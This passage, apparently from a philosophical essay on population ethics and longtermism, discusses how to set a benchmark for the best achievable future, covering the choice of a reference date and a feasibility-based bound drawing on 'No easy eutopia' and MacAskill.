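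"Starting now" also needs a date. The affectable universe shrinks every year, so k would drift downwards even if we learned nothing. The drift is trivial over a century, but a civilisation that plans over billions of years would again disagree with its successors about some gambles. If we chose one date for everyone, it would be hard to explain why it should be ours. Civilisations that began elsewhere billions of years ago could have reached more than we can, and it would be odd if that made the same gamble right for them and wrong for us.

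A more realistic definition would use what people might plausibly achieve. The 99.99th-percentile benchmark in *No easy eutopia* does this, so it excludes technologies that are possible in theory but that nobody is likely to build. However, the probabilities behind it depend partly on what people decide to do. If humanity resolved never to leave the solar system, and was almost certain to keep to that, the best feasible future might be little better than common-sense utopia. A bound calibrated to that future would be close to the low one that MacAskill derives from common sense.
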